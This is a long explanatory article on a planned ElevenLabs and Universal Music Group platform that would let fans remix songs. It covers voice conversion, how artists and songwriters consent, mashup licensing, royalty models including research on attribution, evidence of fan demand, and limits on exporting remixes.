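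A few seconds of audio are now enough to clone a voice, according to Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026), so a fan may only need to record a short clip on a phone. But a few seconds of speech contain little information about how the fan would sound on a long high note. The model has to estimate that, and the cloned voice may sing better than the fan does.

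ElevenLabs already has a voice converter that can turn any recording into any cloned voice and keep details of the performance such as whispers, laughs and accents, according to the company's *Voice changer* documentation. It accepts up to five minutes at a time and supports 29 languages. The documentation doesn't mention singing, which is harder to convert than speech because listeners quickly notice slightly out-of-tune notes.

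ElevenLabs has a separate tool, Vocals, for generated songs. Users upload a selection of their music, and Music v2 learns the tone, texture and style of their voice and uses it in new tracks, according to Mulliner's *Introducing Vocals, a consistent voice for your ElevenMusic songs*. People without a suitable recording can choose a ready-made voice from a library. Vocals does not convert an existing performance, but the same approach might let an artist's synthetic voice sing a fan's lyrics.

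Several things commonly go wrong when software converts singing. If a separator leaves some guitar in the vocal stem, the converter may treat it as part of the voice and produce croaks. Stacked harmonies cause similar trouble because many converters are designed for a single singer. The melody may also be too high or low for the new voice. The software can then strain the voice, move the vocal by an octave or change the key of the whole song.

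Keeping the original performance can improve or worsen the result. A fan whose voice replaces Lind's would keep her phrasing and pitch, and would probably sound like a much better singer than they are. A fan who sings as Lind would keep their own accent and timing, so the result might sound like Lind imitating the fan.

There is some precedent for artists lending their voices to fans. Smithsonian magazine's *YouTube's New A.I. Music Generation Tool Mimics the Voices of Popular Singers* reported that nine musicians, including John Legend, Charli XCX and Demi Lovato, volunteered for YouTube's Dream Track experiment in 2023. It let a small group of creators make short, original songs with AI versions of those voices. These limits probably made it easier for the singers to accept, since an artist risks far less from a short birthday greeting than from letting strangers sing whatever they like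 in her voice. Fans' options on the new platform will probably depend more on what artists allow than on what ElevenLabs can build.

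## How artists and songwriters agree to take part

Universal Music Group's announcement limits the fan platform to music by "participating artists and songwriters", so some will stay out and fans won't get UMG's whole catalogue. The companies haven't explained what participants will agree to, or who can agree on their behalf.

### What an artist could agree to

An artist's consent could cover her whole catalogue, a single song, or one kind of use of a single song. An artist who agreed for her whole catalogue would sign once, and fans could rework everything she has recorded. If she agreed song by song, she could hold back a new single until it had left the charts. Agreeing to each kind of use separately would give her the most control, since she could allow dance remixes of a song but forbid new lyrics in her voice.

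Some artists want to decide case by case which uses to allow. Tatiana Cirisano, an analyst at Midia Research, has heard of artists who would accept changes to their lyrics in one direction but not in another. In On Point's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*, a radio discussion of Spotify's planned remix tool, she imagined a fan adding verses about loving meat to a song by Billie Eilish, whom she believed to be vegan. A platform can easily enforce a "no new lyrics" setting, but to enforce a rule about meat, it would have to check the meaning of every lyric that fans typed, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

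Lind might also change her mind after a year. The platform could stop fans from making new remixes of her songs. Deleting the existing ones would be more disruptive, because some would be mashups with another artist's music and fans might have paid to make them. If ElevenLabs had trained a model on her recordings, deleting the recordings would not remove what the model had learned, and the company might have to train a new model without them. The companies have not disclosed whether artists can withdraw.

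Lind's existing contract may settle some of this. A label that owns a recording can usually license it without asking the singer, although many established artists have negotiated a veto over remixes, samples or advertisements. A new artist on a standard contract may have no such veto. An opt-in rule would give such an artist one, but UMG could later withdraw it unless it had made a binding promise not to.

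Older contracts rarely mention synthetic voices, so a label and a singer can read the same clause differently. In the United States, a 2024 agreement between the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the major labels partly addresses this. It requires a label to get a singer's clear consent, and give details of the intended use, before releasing a recording with a digital replica of the singer's voice. It is unclear whether this would cover a remix that a fan makes on another company's platform.

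When an artist dies, the label and publisher generally keep their rights, while the heirs inherit the artist's royalties and any vetoes that survive under the contract. Protection for the artist's voice varies more by location. It lasts 70 years after death in California and 40 for performers in New York, but many places offer none. In 2024 Drake released a track with an AI imitation of Tupac Shakur's voice, then withdrew it after Shakur's estate threatened to sue.

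Living songwriters can also give up the decision by selling their songs. Bob Dylan sold his songwriting catalogue to UMG in 2020 and his recordings to Sony soon afterwards. To let fans remix one of those recordings, ElevenLabs would need UMG's permission for the composition and Sony's for the recording. Whether Dylan would also have to agree depends on the terms of the sales and the platform's rules.

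### Opt-in or opt-out

If an artist never answers the label's email, her songs stay off an opt-in service but go onto an opt-out one. The choice between the two matters most for people who are hard to reach, such as retired musicians and the heirs of forgotten songwriters.

News reports differed on whether artists would have to opt in to Spotify's remix tool or opt out of it. Graves (2026), in *Spotify and UMG Sign Licensing Deal to Allow for AI-Generated Covers*, wrote that artists could "opt out or participate". Gadget Hacks, citing The Verge, also described an opt-out but added that neither company had clarified the default. Music In Africa's *Spotify, UMG announce AI-powered covers and remix feature* said the tool would cover only artists and songwriters who had opted in.

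Spotify's own statements support opt-in, although its announcement of the UMG deal uses neither "opt-in" nor "opt-out". There, Spotify refers to "participating artists and songwriters" and promises consent, credit and compensation for those "that take part". It was clearer in its October 2025 principles, under which artists and rightsholders "will choose if and how to participate", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to develop ‘artist-first’ AI music products*. In its announcement about Merlin, the independent labels' licensing body, Spotify gives artists "the option to participate". Artists who have to choose to take part are excluded until they do, and none of these statements suggests that Spotify would include a song merely because nobody had objected. The reports of an opt-out probably used the term loosely to mean that artists can decline.

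The phrase "artists and rightsholders" leaves unclear whether artists choose for themselves, because a label is a rightsholder and could choose for them. Later reporting by the Financial Times mostly settles this. According to Music Business Worldwide's account of that reporting, artists will decide for themselves even when their label has licensed its catalogue. Songwriters seem to have a choice too, since Spotify describes its deal with the music publisher Kobalt as covering "participating songwriters".

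Believe, a French music company, and its self-release service TuneCore have published a more detailed procedure for the same tool. Artists and labels first decide whether they want Believe to consider them for AI programmes. Those who say yes then receive information about Spotify's tool and must opt in separately to take part, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify's AI Remix Tool* (2026).

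UMG's deal with Udio, announced in October 2025, will also limit users to songs whose creators have opted in, according to Rolling Stone's *Why the Biggest Record Company Is Teaming Up With the AI-Music Company*, published the day after the announcement. Michael Nash, UMG's chief digital officer, told the magazine that artists would have "enormous control over the parameters" of what fans do.

Nash described training differently, saying that UMG was still deciding which music Udio could train on and was looking at "where we have rights and the ability to convey our content". That criterion depends on UMG's contracts rather than on artists' wishes, so UMG could license an artist's songs for training even if she kept them away from Udio's users. A source at UMG told Rolling Stone, though, that the company was clearing rights rigorously and would not hand over its entire catalogue.

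| | Udio | Spotify | ElevenLabs fan platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Opt-in | Opt-in | Probably opt-in |
| Who decides | The song's creators | Each artist, even if the label has signed; songwriters also take part by choice | "Participating artists and songwriters" |
| Limits on particular uses | Promised to artists, without details | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Permission to train | UMG is clearing part of its catalogue | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
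| Withdrawal | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Because the platform is opt-in, artists also have to be persuaded to join. UMG and Spotify have been meeting them individually, and one person told the Financial Times that today's major stars had been harder to sign up than some veterans. In an October interview, Olivia Rodrigo, a UMG artist, called never using AI in her music a "hard line", though she was talking about her own work and not Spotify's tool. ElevenLabs will ask many of the same people for something similar, so it may face the same reluctance.

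### When one of two writers refuses

Suppose Hanne Lind and her label want the song "Slow Tram Home" on the platform. Joel Marsh, who co-wrote the song and whose half UMG publishes, wants it there too. His co-writer, Petra Costa, refuses, and her independent publisher, Fennel Songs, supports her.

Fennel's refusal would block the licence in Britain. In the United States, UMG's publishing arm could by default license the whole composition without her, but publishers seldom use this power. They usually license only the share they control, a practice called fractional licensing, so UMG's licence would probably give ElevenLabs only half of "Slow Tram Home". A service cannot play half a composition, so in effect it needs a licence for every share. Publishers have good reason to keep this practice, because if UMG licensed Fennel's share, another publisher could license UMG's share of a different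 song, possibly at a lower price.

In 2016, the US Justice Department challenged fractional licensing by deciding that ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American collecting societies, had to offer licences covering the whole of every song in their repertoires. BMI took the matter to court and won, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017. The case shows how firmly the industry holds to licensing by share, though it doesn't directly govern a remix platform because it concerned public performance and the societies' special settlements with the government.

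If Costa wrote only the words, ElevenLabs might avoid needing her agreement by offering an instrumental remix, which would contain nothing she wrote. This could work in Britain, where words and music have separate copyrights. It would help less in the United States, where two people who set out to write a song together normally co-own all of it, so Costa would still own a share of the tune.

Costa and Fennel could also disagree. If Fennel said yes and Costa said no, the legal outcome would depend on whether Costa's publishing contract gives her a veto. A platform that promises songwriters a choice ought to respect her refusal even without one, but the companies haven't explained how they would handle this. The Music Artists Coalition, founded by the manager Irving Azoff, raised the same problem about Udio, asking how UMG would settle disagreements over songs with several creators.

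### Counting the consents for a mashup

A strict opt-in rule would require six consents for "Slow Tram Home" alone. Three companies would have to agree (the label Northgate, UMG's publishing arm and Fennel Songs), and so would Lind, Marsh and Costa.

Suppose a fan wants to combine it with song B, which has a different singer on another UMG label and two different writers. UMG publishes one of them and a second independent publisher has the other. The mashup then needs twice as many consents:

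| Whose consent | Number | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the recordings | 2 | UMG, through its two labels |
| UMG's shares of the compositions | 2 | UMG's publishing arm |
| Other shares of the compositions | 2 | Two independent publishers |
| Singers | 2 | Each singer |
| Songwriters | 4 | Each writer |
| **Total** | **12** | |

One agreement with UMG could cover four of the twelve consents. ElevenLabs would still need consent from two outside publishers and six individuals. Copyright law would normally require only the six company consents, since the mashup uses real vocals and no synthetic voice. The individuals' consent is needed because of the opt-in rule, or because their contracts give them a veto.

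Even if each party is unlikely to refuse, the chance that at least one will can be high. If each of the six parties to a song had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all six would agree 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and all twelve parties to a mashup of two songs would agree 28% of the time (0.9¹²). These figures are probably too low, since a songwriter may well follow the singer's lead rather than decide independently. But many hits have more than two writers. Cirisano gave the example of a song with five songwriters and two producers, all of whom would need to opt in and some of whom would probably not be signed to UMG. With the singer, that makes eight people, or sixteen for a mashup of two such songs.

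Artists might also want a say in which songs the platform combines with theirs. A catalogue of only 1,000 songs contains 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for anyone to approve one at a time. Artists would need general rules, such as a list of performers or genres to exclude.

Spotify's tool may let a fan make a song sound as if a different artist were covering it, according to the Financial Times. If ElevenLabs offered this feature through voice conversion, it would need the second singer's consent to use her voice, as well as all the permissions for the song.

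### UMG's policy on artists' voices

In an October 2025 memo to staff, Grainge said UMG would not license any AI model that used an artist's voice, or made new songs incorporating the artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. If UMG has kept to this policy, the fan platform will have to be opt-in for performers, whatever "participating" means in the announcement. However, the policy is a public commitment by the company, and it doesn't specify whether an artist must agree to each use separately.

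UMG had initially opposed AI imitations of its artists. In April 2023 an anonymous creator called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, who both recorded for UMG. It spread quickly on TikTok and the streaming services, which removed it within about two weeks. UMG responded that everyone in the music business had to choose whether to side with artists and fans or with deepfakes and fraud. It also argued that training AI on its artists' music without permission broke copyright law.

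Copyright did little to protect the two voices. YouTube said it removed a copy of the song because of a valid complaint about a sample, reportedly a short spoken tag used by the producer Metro Boomin. Without that sample, UMG would have had a much weaker copyright claim, because the song was newly written and the voices were imitations. Three months later, Jeffrey Harleston, UMG's general counsel, asked a United States Senate subcommittee for a national right of publicity. The company later backed the NO FAKES bill, which would give people control over digital replicas of their voices.

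Some artists are seeking their own protection. Taylor Swift, whose music UMG releases, applied in April 2026 to trademark the sound of her voice, according to Information Age's *Spotify launches AI remix era*.

### ElevenLabs' record with voices

In November 2025, ElevenLabs opened the Iconic Marketplace, which offers the voices of more than 25 well-known figures. Staniszewski called it "a true breakthrough for ethical sourcing", according to Music Business Worldwide. Separately, Matthew McConaughey, an investor in ElevenLabs, has used its technology to make a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter in his own voice.

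Approving each request individually is reasonable for an advertising campaign, where a famous person's agent can read the script before agreeing. It would not work for a fan platform with thousands of requests an hour. Singers would instead have to set their rules in advance and trust ElevenLabs to apply them.

Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, voice actors who narrate audiobooks, sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware over cloned voices. The company settled the suit in the same month that it opened the marketplace, so no court decided whether their allegations were true.

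The Illinois class action over voiceprints began on 11 May 2026, also in federal court, and was still pending on 10 September. It appears to rest on the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a case with a large class can be expensive. The law could also affect the fan platform directly, because a fan who records their own voice to sing a UMG song may be giving ElevenLabs a voiceprint. In that case, the company would need the fan's written consent as well as the artist's.

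ElevenLabs has a better record on consent in its music licences. Kobalt's clients had to opt in, and all of Merlin's deals work the same way, according to Billboard. In both music and voices, the people who gave consent had a publisher, a licensing body or an agent to negotiate for them. The people who sued, mostly narrators and journalists, complain that nobody asked them. UMG's stars can expect ElevenLabs to ask them, but backing singers and session musicians face a greater risk of not being asked, since they may perform on a recording without having any say over its use.

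### What artists' organisations want

Most organisations that speak for artists have accepted that labels will license music for AI, and their complaints are about how the labels do it. In 2023 the Council of Music Makers, an alliance of British bodies for artists, songwriters, producers and managers, called for labels and publishers to get music-makers' consent before licensing their work for AI, and for AI companies to be open about the music they use. Azoff made similar demands after the Udio deal, asking for creative control, fair compensation and "clarity about deals being done".

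Nash replied to artists that they currently have no control over AI versions of their music and earn very little from them, so a licensed service that offered control and better pay would be "a pretty attractive proposition". He accepted that some artists would not want to join the first wave. His reply is fair on control, at least for artists who can set their own limits. It doesn't address Azoff's point about clarity, because an artist can't easily judge an offer when the main agreement between the label and the AI company is secret.

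Damon Krukowski, a musician who works on AI and streaming for the labour group United Musicians and Allied Workers, objects to how companies make these decisions. He told On Point that nobody he knew had been consulted about Spotify's tool. In his view, the largest companies agree the terms and everyone else can only accept them or leave. He doubts that leaving streaming is a real choice for a professional, since it brings in 84% of recorded-music revenue in the United States.

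That argument is stronger against streaming as a whole than against a remix tool. An artist who declines Spotify's tool can still have her original songs on Spotify, and she loses only any income or listeners the remixes would have brought her. Charlie Lexton, Merlin's chief executive, defends the tool as giving artists a choice and a chance to earn extra income.

The pressure on artists to take part could still grow. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, told investors in September that an artist whose fans make remixes gets a larger share of the streaming pool. If the pool stays the same size, others must get less, and artists who refuse remixes are the most likely to lose out. The Financial Times reports that Spotify is also working on a way to count remix plays toward the original songs on its charts, which would put artists who stay out at a disadvantage there too.

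ElevenLabs' platform will probably put less pressure on artists at first, because most people listen to music elsewhere and artists who refuse to take part won't necessarily lose streams. A young artist may still find it hard to say no if the request comes from the label that sets the promotion budget for her next album. Christopher Wares, who teaches music business at Berklee College of Music, told On Point that a licensed opt-in model was better than unauthorised use, but that emerging artists would need help understanding which rights they were giving away.

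## How the money could be earned and divided

The only public promise about pay comes from Staniszewski, who said in Universal Music Group's announcement that artists and songwriters will be "fairly compensated". How much they receive will depend on what fans pay, how much the platform keeps, which uses of a song earn money, how the money is split between the recording and the composition, and what labels and publishers deduct before paying artists and songwriters. The companies have not disclosed any of these terms.

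### From the fan to the songwriter

The best guide to the planned platform's price is ElevenMusic, which relaunched in April with seven songs a day for free and up to 500 tracks a month for $9.99, PYMNTS reported. ElevenLabs could charge more for famous songs, or sell individual remixes instead of a subscription. Individual sales are simple to account for because each is tied to a known song, but subscription revenue goes into a pool that the companies have to divide by some rule.

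ElevenLabs will keep part of the income. Streaming services typically keep around a third of their revenue and pay out the rest. ElevenLabs could argue for a larger share because generating a new version of a song takes more computing than playing an existing one. UMG could reply that few people would subscribe without the songs. UMG might also want a guaranteed minimum, but some of that money could be hard to divide. If ElevenLabs guaranteed $10 million and fans' activity accounted for only $6 million, UMG would have $4 million that wasn't tied to any particular song.

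Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 fans each pay $10 for a month and ElevenLabs keeps 40%, leaving $6,000 for rights holders. Suppose also that fans use only two songs, X and Y. They make more versions of X but listen far more often to versions of Y.

| | Song X | Song Y |
|---|---|---|
| Versions created | 600 | 400 |
| Plays of those versions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Payment by creation | $3,600 | $2,400 |
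| Payment by play | $600 | $5,400 |
| Half the pool by each method | $2,100 | $3,900 |

X earns six times as much by creation as by play. Payment by creation suits songs that people enjoy taking apart, even if nobody listens to the results twice. Payment by play favours songs whose new versions find an audience. (The pool works out at 60 cents a play, far above real streaming rates, because these fans listen to only ten versions each.)

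Both methods are open to abuse. A single subscriber with ElevenMusic's 500-track allowance could make 500 more versions of Y, giving Y 900 of the 1,500 creations. Y would then earn $3,600 and X $2,400, reversing the original result. Bots can fake plays. In March 2026 Nash, UMG's chief digital officer, told investors that Deezer, a French streaming service, had identified 85% of its streams of AI music as fraudulent, according to Complete Music Update's *Lucian is the hostess with the mostess* (2026). One remedy is to divide each fan's money only among the songs that fan used, so nobody in this example could redirect more than $6.

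The companies also have to decide what counts as a use when a fan generates ten takes and keeps one, or plays eight seconds of a remix and deletes it. A mashup of two songs could count as half a use of each, or the song that supplies the vocal could count for more.

If they choose payment by play and Y earns $5,400, the next decision is how to split that money between the recording and the composition. On ordinary streaming services, the recording gets roughly four-fifths. Some publishers want an equal split for AI. The table uses invented but fairly ordinary contract terms, under which the label pays the singer 25% of what the recording earns, and two writers share the composition's earnings equally after their publishers take 20%.

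| | 80/20 split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | $4,320 | $2,700 |
| Composition | $1,080 | $2,700 |
| Singer's royalty | $1,080 | $675 |
| Each writer's royalty | $432 | $1,080 |

A fixed split fits some uses poorly. If a fan replaces the drums but keeps the singer and band, most of the original recording remains. If the software generates a salsa version from only the tune and words, it may use none of the recording, and giving four-fifths of the income to the recording's owner would be hard to justify. A larger share for compositions would also send more of the income from UMG's hits to outside publishers.

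The singer may not receive her $1,080 either. Labels usually pay artists an advance and keep their royalties until the advance is repaid, so if she still owes the label, the money would reduce her debt and she would get no cash. A label can choose to waive this rule. When Taylor Swift signed with UMG in 2018, she announced that the company had agreed to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify shares with its artists, without deducting what they owed. Nobody has announced a similar promise for the ElevenLabs deal.

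### What comparable licences pay

ElevenLabs' 2025 deal with Kobalt is the best-documented precedent because Billboard obtained an email explaining it to Kobalt's clients. The licence is worldwide and lasts two years. ElevenLabs pays into a royalty pool, and each participant's share depends on how many of their works helped train the model. A writer with 50 songs in a training set of 100,000 would start with 0.05% of the pool. Kobalt then adjusts the shares for the songs' popularity on other digital services, although Billboard's source would not specify the measures. Merlin's deal reportedly has a similar structure. The size of the pool is not public.

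Payments under this scheme don't depend on what users generate. That makes sense for a model that blends patterns from thousands of songs, but it would work badly for the fan platform, because a song that fans remixed a million times would earn no more than an equally popular song that nobody remixed. ElevenLabs has not disclosed how it pays for remixes of artists' tracks in ElevenMusic, and PYMNTS could not confirm whether the Kobalt and Merlin terms still apply there.

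At first, ElevenLabs accepted only music whose recording and composition were both wholly controlled by Merlin's members and Kobalt. This avoided disputes with outside co-owners, but the same rule would exclude many of UMG's hits because they often have several publishers.

Kobalt also obtained a "most favoured nation" clause, which promises it terms as good as those of any other label or publisher. Billboard interpreted this as valuing compositions and recordings equally, which publishers have long wanted. David Israelite, head of the US National Music Publishers' Association, told independent publishers in 2025 that the song is "just as valuable, if not more" than the recording in an AI model. The clause may not apply to the UMG deal, since Kobalt negotiated it for the original Eleven Music model and the fan platform is a separate product. If it does, ElevenLabs might have to offer Kobalt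 any better rate it gave UMG.

Spotify's planned tool is closer in function to the fan platform. The Financial Times, as relayed by Music Business Worldwide, reported that subscribers would pay a monthly fee on top of Premium and that royalties from fans' remixes would go to the original artists. All Spotify users will be able to play the remixes, not just those who pay to make them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026). The tool could therefore earn money from both the add-on and ordinary listening. Spotify and UMG describe this income as additional to existing royalties, but they have not published how it would be split between Spotify and rights holders, or between recordings and compositions.

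Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, confirmed that the company already shares revenue with Warner Music Group but declined to give financial terms, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Suno pays its partners from the day its new models launched, and they decide how to pass the money on, according to 林's report for a Taiwanese news site, *Suno推v6授權模型，AI做歌的收入怎麼分？* (2026). The public announcements list no rates for individuals, payment dates or deductions. Warner and BMG, another partner, have promised to pay artists and songwriters, but neither has disclosed how much, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*.

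Accounts differ on whether artists are earning anything yet, probably because they describe different payments. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told staff that its artists and songwriters "will share in revenue" from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. He was describing income from Suno's existing subscriptions, but he gave no date or percentage, so Warner songwriters still can't work out what to expect. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reported that labels were being paid immediately while artists had to wait for a product that did not exist. It was describing future features built around individual artists who opt in.

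Collecting societies have published more of their terms. In 2024 GEMA, which represents songwriters and publishers in Germany, proposed a licence under which the provider of a music generator would pay 30% of its net income, subject to a minimum. GEMA also wants a share of what the generated music earns later, for example as background music. The licence covers only compositions. In the invented example above, compositions get 12% of what fans pay under the 80/20 split and 30% under the equal one. GEMA's rate would therefore require a roughly equal split, even on a platform that pays out 60%.

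STIM, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, introduced an AI licence in September 2025. It combines licence fees with a share of revenue, and it requires AI companies to use third-party technology from Sureel to trace generated music back to the works used in training. The licence is an early commercial test of this kind of tracing, which researchers have found hard to put into practice.

### Paying by influence

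Under payment by influence, a songwriter earns more when her music contributes more to what a model generates. Researchers usually define a song's influence as how much the output would have differed if the song had not been in the training data. Measuring this directly requires removing the song and retraining the model. *ARIA* (2026) describes this as computationally infeasible for large audio models, so developers have to estimate influence from the finished model. Searching for similar-sounding songs takes less computation, but *ARIA* found that the results depend on what the search software was trained to detect and don't show what influenced the generator.

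Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether the estimates are good enough to set royalties. They further trained Stable Audio Open, a freely available audio generator, on the catalogues of 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each with one artist left out, to measure how much each catalogue actually contributed to 200 generated pieces. Two estimation methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of roughly a thousand. For several artists, one method gave a positive contribution and the other a negative one. Such errors make the scores unsuitable for setting royalties, even if the ranking is still usable.

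Their payment formula is a fixed fee plus a royalty:

payment = *f* + *r* × (measured contribution × revenue)

Here *f* is the fee and *r* is the royalty rate. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting *r* to *I*/*α*, kept between 0 and 1. *I* measures how closely the scores track true contributions. In the simplest case, it ranges from 0 for useless scores to 1 for perfect ones. *α* measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income. With *α* at 2, perfect scores would justify a rate of 50%. For the median artist, the signal in the scores was about a twentieth as strong as the noise, which makes *I* about 0.05. The recommended rate would then be about 2.4%, so nearly all of the payment would be a fixed fee.

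At most one of the 22 catalogues was measured precisely enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee, and none was when *α* was 2. A second experiment, which used written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, also found none that were measured precisely enough. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal would have to become 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise to close even half the gap between current methods and perfect measurement.

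The case for royalties in this framework also depends on valuing fairness or a similar goal. Under the same framework, a platform that cares only about profit should pay a fixed fee, however good the measurements are, because artists demand extra money for accepting an uncertain income. The experiments were small compared with commercial training and did not test Sureel's system, so they justify asking STIM and Sureel for evidence but do not prove that their method fails.

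ElevenLabs can avoid the problem for most of what the fan platform will offer. A fan who remixes "Slow Tram Home" has to select it, so the platform can record the choice and pay for it without estimating anything. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) advocate this approach for generated music more broadly in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*. Their generator, MixAudio, works only from registered recordings and logs which ones it used for each instrumental part. Most of the team works for Neutune, which builds MixAudio.

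A log can show that the software received a recording but not that the recording affected the result, so Kim and colleagues tested this by swapping MixAudio's inputs. They gave it one recording to set the sound of a new part and another to set its harmony. When they replaced the first, the new part's similarity in tone to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 typical of a matching pair. When they replaced the second, the harmony followed the new recording and the tone barely changed. They propose linking the first kind of influence to payment for recordings and the second to payment for compositions. This is a neat way to split the money, but MixAudio generates only instrumental parts, so the test leaves out singing, which is what many fans would most want to change.

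UMG may be planning something similar. A patent portfolio linked to the company covers artist approval, automated revenue distribution and watermarking for AI versions of songs, according to Music Business Worldwide. Logs would still miss some contributions. If a fan asks for new drums and a model trained on thousands of recordings generates them, the log shows only the song the fan chose. ElevenLabs could pay for that training with fixed fees or a pool like Kobalt's, and use the logs to pay for the songs that fans select.

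### Whether fans will pay

Much of the public evidence of demand comes from UMG, which wants investors to believe in the product. In October 2025 Nash told them that half of American music consumers were "very interested" in AI in relation to music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal's Q3 earnings call*. He said they wanted better recommendations, discovery and playlists. Artist simulation ranked last. This suggests demand for better search and recommendations on a streaming service, but it is poor evidence of demand for a remix platform, and even weaker evidence for one with synthetic voices.

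In March 2026 Nash presented a larger survey of 28,000 people in 13 countries. About half of consumers under 45 expressed interest in AI for music, and this time the examples included remixing and reinterpreting favourite songs. Complete Music Update noticed in his slides that the figure came from a subset of 8,988 people, 32% of the full sample, whom UMG had already classified as open to AI in music. Even if half of that subset were interested, at all ages, that would be 16% of everyone surveyed, and interest is much weaker than willingness to pay $10 a month. UMG had not published the questions.

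Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025 for the streaming service Deezer, so the survey was independent of the record labels but not of the music business. It asked mainly about songs made entirely by AI, and 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter them out. A similar figure in UMG's survey was 67%. The gap suggests that answers depend heavily on the wording and on who is asked. Neither survey is much of a guide to opinions on remixes, since someone who dislikes AI performers might still enjoy hearing a favourite singer over a disco beat.

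What people have actually bought is better evidence:

| Product | Paying users | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Suno | About 2 million of 100 million users | Making new songs, with rights to sell those they download |
| Tencent Music's Super-VIP tier | 15 million, about 12% of paying users | A premium subscription at five times the usual price |
| The fan platform | None yet | Remixes, mashups and voice features |

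Complete Music Update reported that Suno's revenue was $300 million a year, which works out to about $12.50 a month for each of its roughly two million paying users. That fits its plans, which cost $8 or $24 a month with yearly billing. So people will pay to make music with AI, but some of them are buying the right to release and sell their songs, which a fan would probably not get with a remix of a UMG hit. Suno also lets people create new songs, and it's unclear how many of them would pay to change somebody else's.

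Tencent Music, China's largest music streaming company, shows that devoted listeners will pay much more than the standard price for extras. UMG uses this to support its estimate that at least 20% of subscribers are potential customers for a more expensive tier. Complete Music Update noted that UMG was already using the 20% figure in 2024, when the extras were better sound and exclusive content, and doubted that the same people would necessarily pay for AI features.

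Spotify had 293 million paying subscribers at the end of March 2026. If 1% of them paid $4.50 a month for the remix tool, it would bring in roughly $158 million a year, and a two-thirds share would give all rights holders about $105 million. Even if UMG received all of that $105 million, it would be just under 2% of what UMG earned from streaming subscriptions in 2025. A much larger share of listeners will need to pay, on Spotify or elsewhere, for remixing to add much to UMG's revenue. A smaller paying audience could still make a difference to the income of an individual artist with devoted fans.

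### New revenue or displaced plays

Labels and platforms describe this income as new. Kyncl, for example, called it a "creation-based revenue stream", separate from listening. But it could replace some of the income from listening, because a fan who spends an evening with disco versions of a song isn't playing the original.

If fans move some of their listening to the new platform, who loses money, and how much, depends on how streaming services pay. Suppose a fan pays Spotify $12 a month and about $8 goes to rights holders. If she moves a third of her listening to the ElevenLabs platform but keeps her Spotify subscription, Spotify still pays out $8, but less of it goes to the artists she used to play and more goes to others. Rights holders as a group lose money only if she cancels or downgrades, or if she listens on a free service, where fewer plays mean fewer advertisements. The platform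 could therefore increase the industry's revenue without increasing a particular singer's income.

That singer can still earn more overall. If each play of an original earns $0.004, a commonly quoted rough figure, one extra dollar from a fan's remixing makes up for 250 lost plays. But these amounts are what rights holders receive, and the singer's own earnings depend on her contracts. A songwriter could lose money if the remix platform gave compositions a smaller share than streaming does, even if the label gained.

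Spotify's tool carries a different risk because the remixes will be on the same service as the originals. The add-on fee brings in new money, but when people who don't pay it listen to remixes, their plays mostly redivide the existing royalty pool. Nash told investors that UMG's agreements with streaming services keep purely AI-generated tracks out of that pool. A licensed remix of a human recording is presumably not purely AI-generated, so this protection may not cover it.

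Complete Music Update has a broader objection to UMG's talk of income from "superfans", its most devoted listeners. It looked at two services that Grainge had praised. It found that Stationhead, which hosts listening parties, mostly drives streams that UMG already counts as subscription revenue, and that Even sells records and merchandise that UMG already counts as physical sales. This objection applies less to a separate subscription to the fan platform, which would charge for something fans can't buy as a record or an ordinary stream. The subscription would still compete with vinyl, merchandise and other subscriptions for fans' money.

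Older artists have the least to lose from fan remixes. Söderström told investors that musicians from the 1980s and 1990s currently have to hope another artist will cover or remix their songs, and could soon rely on their fans instead. If few people still play a song, remixes can't take many plays from it, and a popular one might send listeners back to the original. But a remix released in the same week as a star's new single competes with the recording she is trying to promote.

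## What fans may do with what they make

Neither Universal Music Group nor ElevenLabs has said whether fans may download their versions, publish them elsewhere or sell them. In Universal's announcement, the companies promise fans new ways to "co-create" with artists' music, but co-creating a song does not necessarily include the right to keep a copy. The Next Web asked at the time who would own a fan's version and whether it could go on a streaming service, but the companies have not answered publicly.

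### Three existing designs

Udio's agreement with UMG created a walled garden, meaning users can play and share their songs within the service but can't take them elsewhere. Subscribers can't upload their songs to streaming services or use them in their own videos, according to Bloomberg's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025).

Spotify plans a much larger closed platform, where all of its users, 761 million by its own count, will be able to play the remixes that paying fans make. It is also building a way to include remixes in playlists, Music Business Worldwide reported. Spotify has not announced whether fans can export their remixes as files. The Spotify announcement describes covers and remixes "on the Spotify platform", so they will probably stay there. Even a download button might not let fans export them, because the songs that Premium subscribers download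 today are encrypted copies that play only in Spotify's app.

Suno lets paying users release their songs commercially and download them as ordinary audio files, up to a monthly cap. When it settled with Warner Music Group in November 2025, it said that free users would lose downloads but could still play and share their songs, and that subscribers who reached the cap could buy more downloads.

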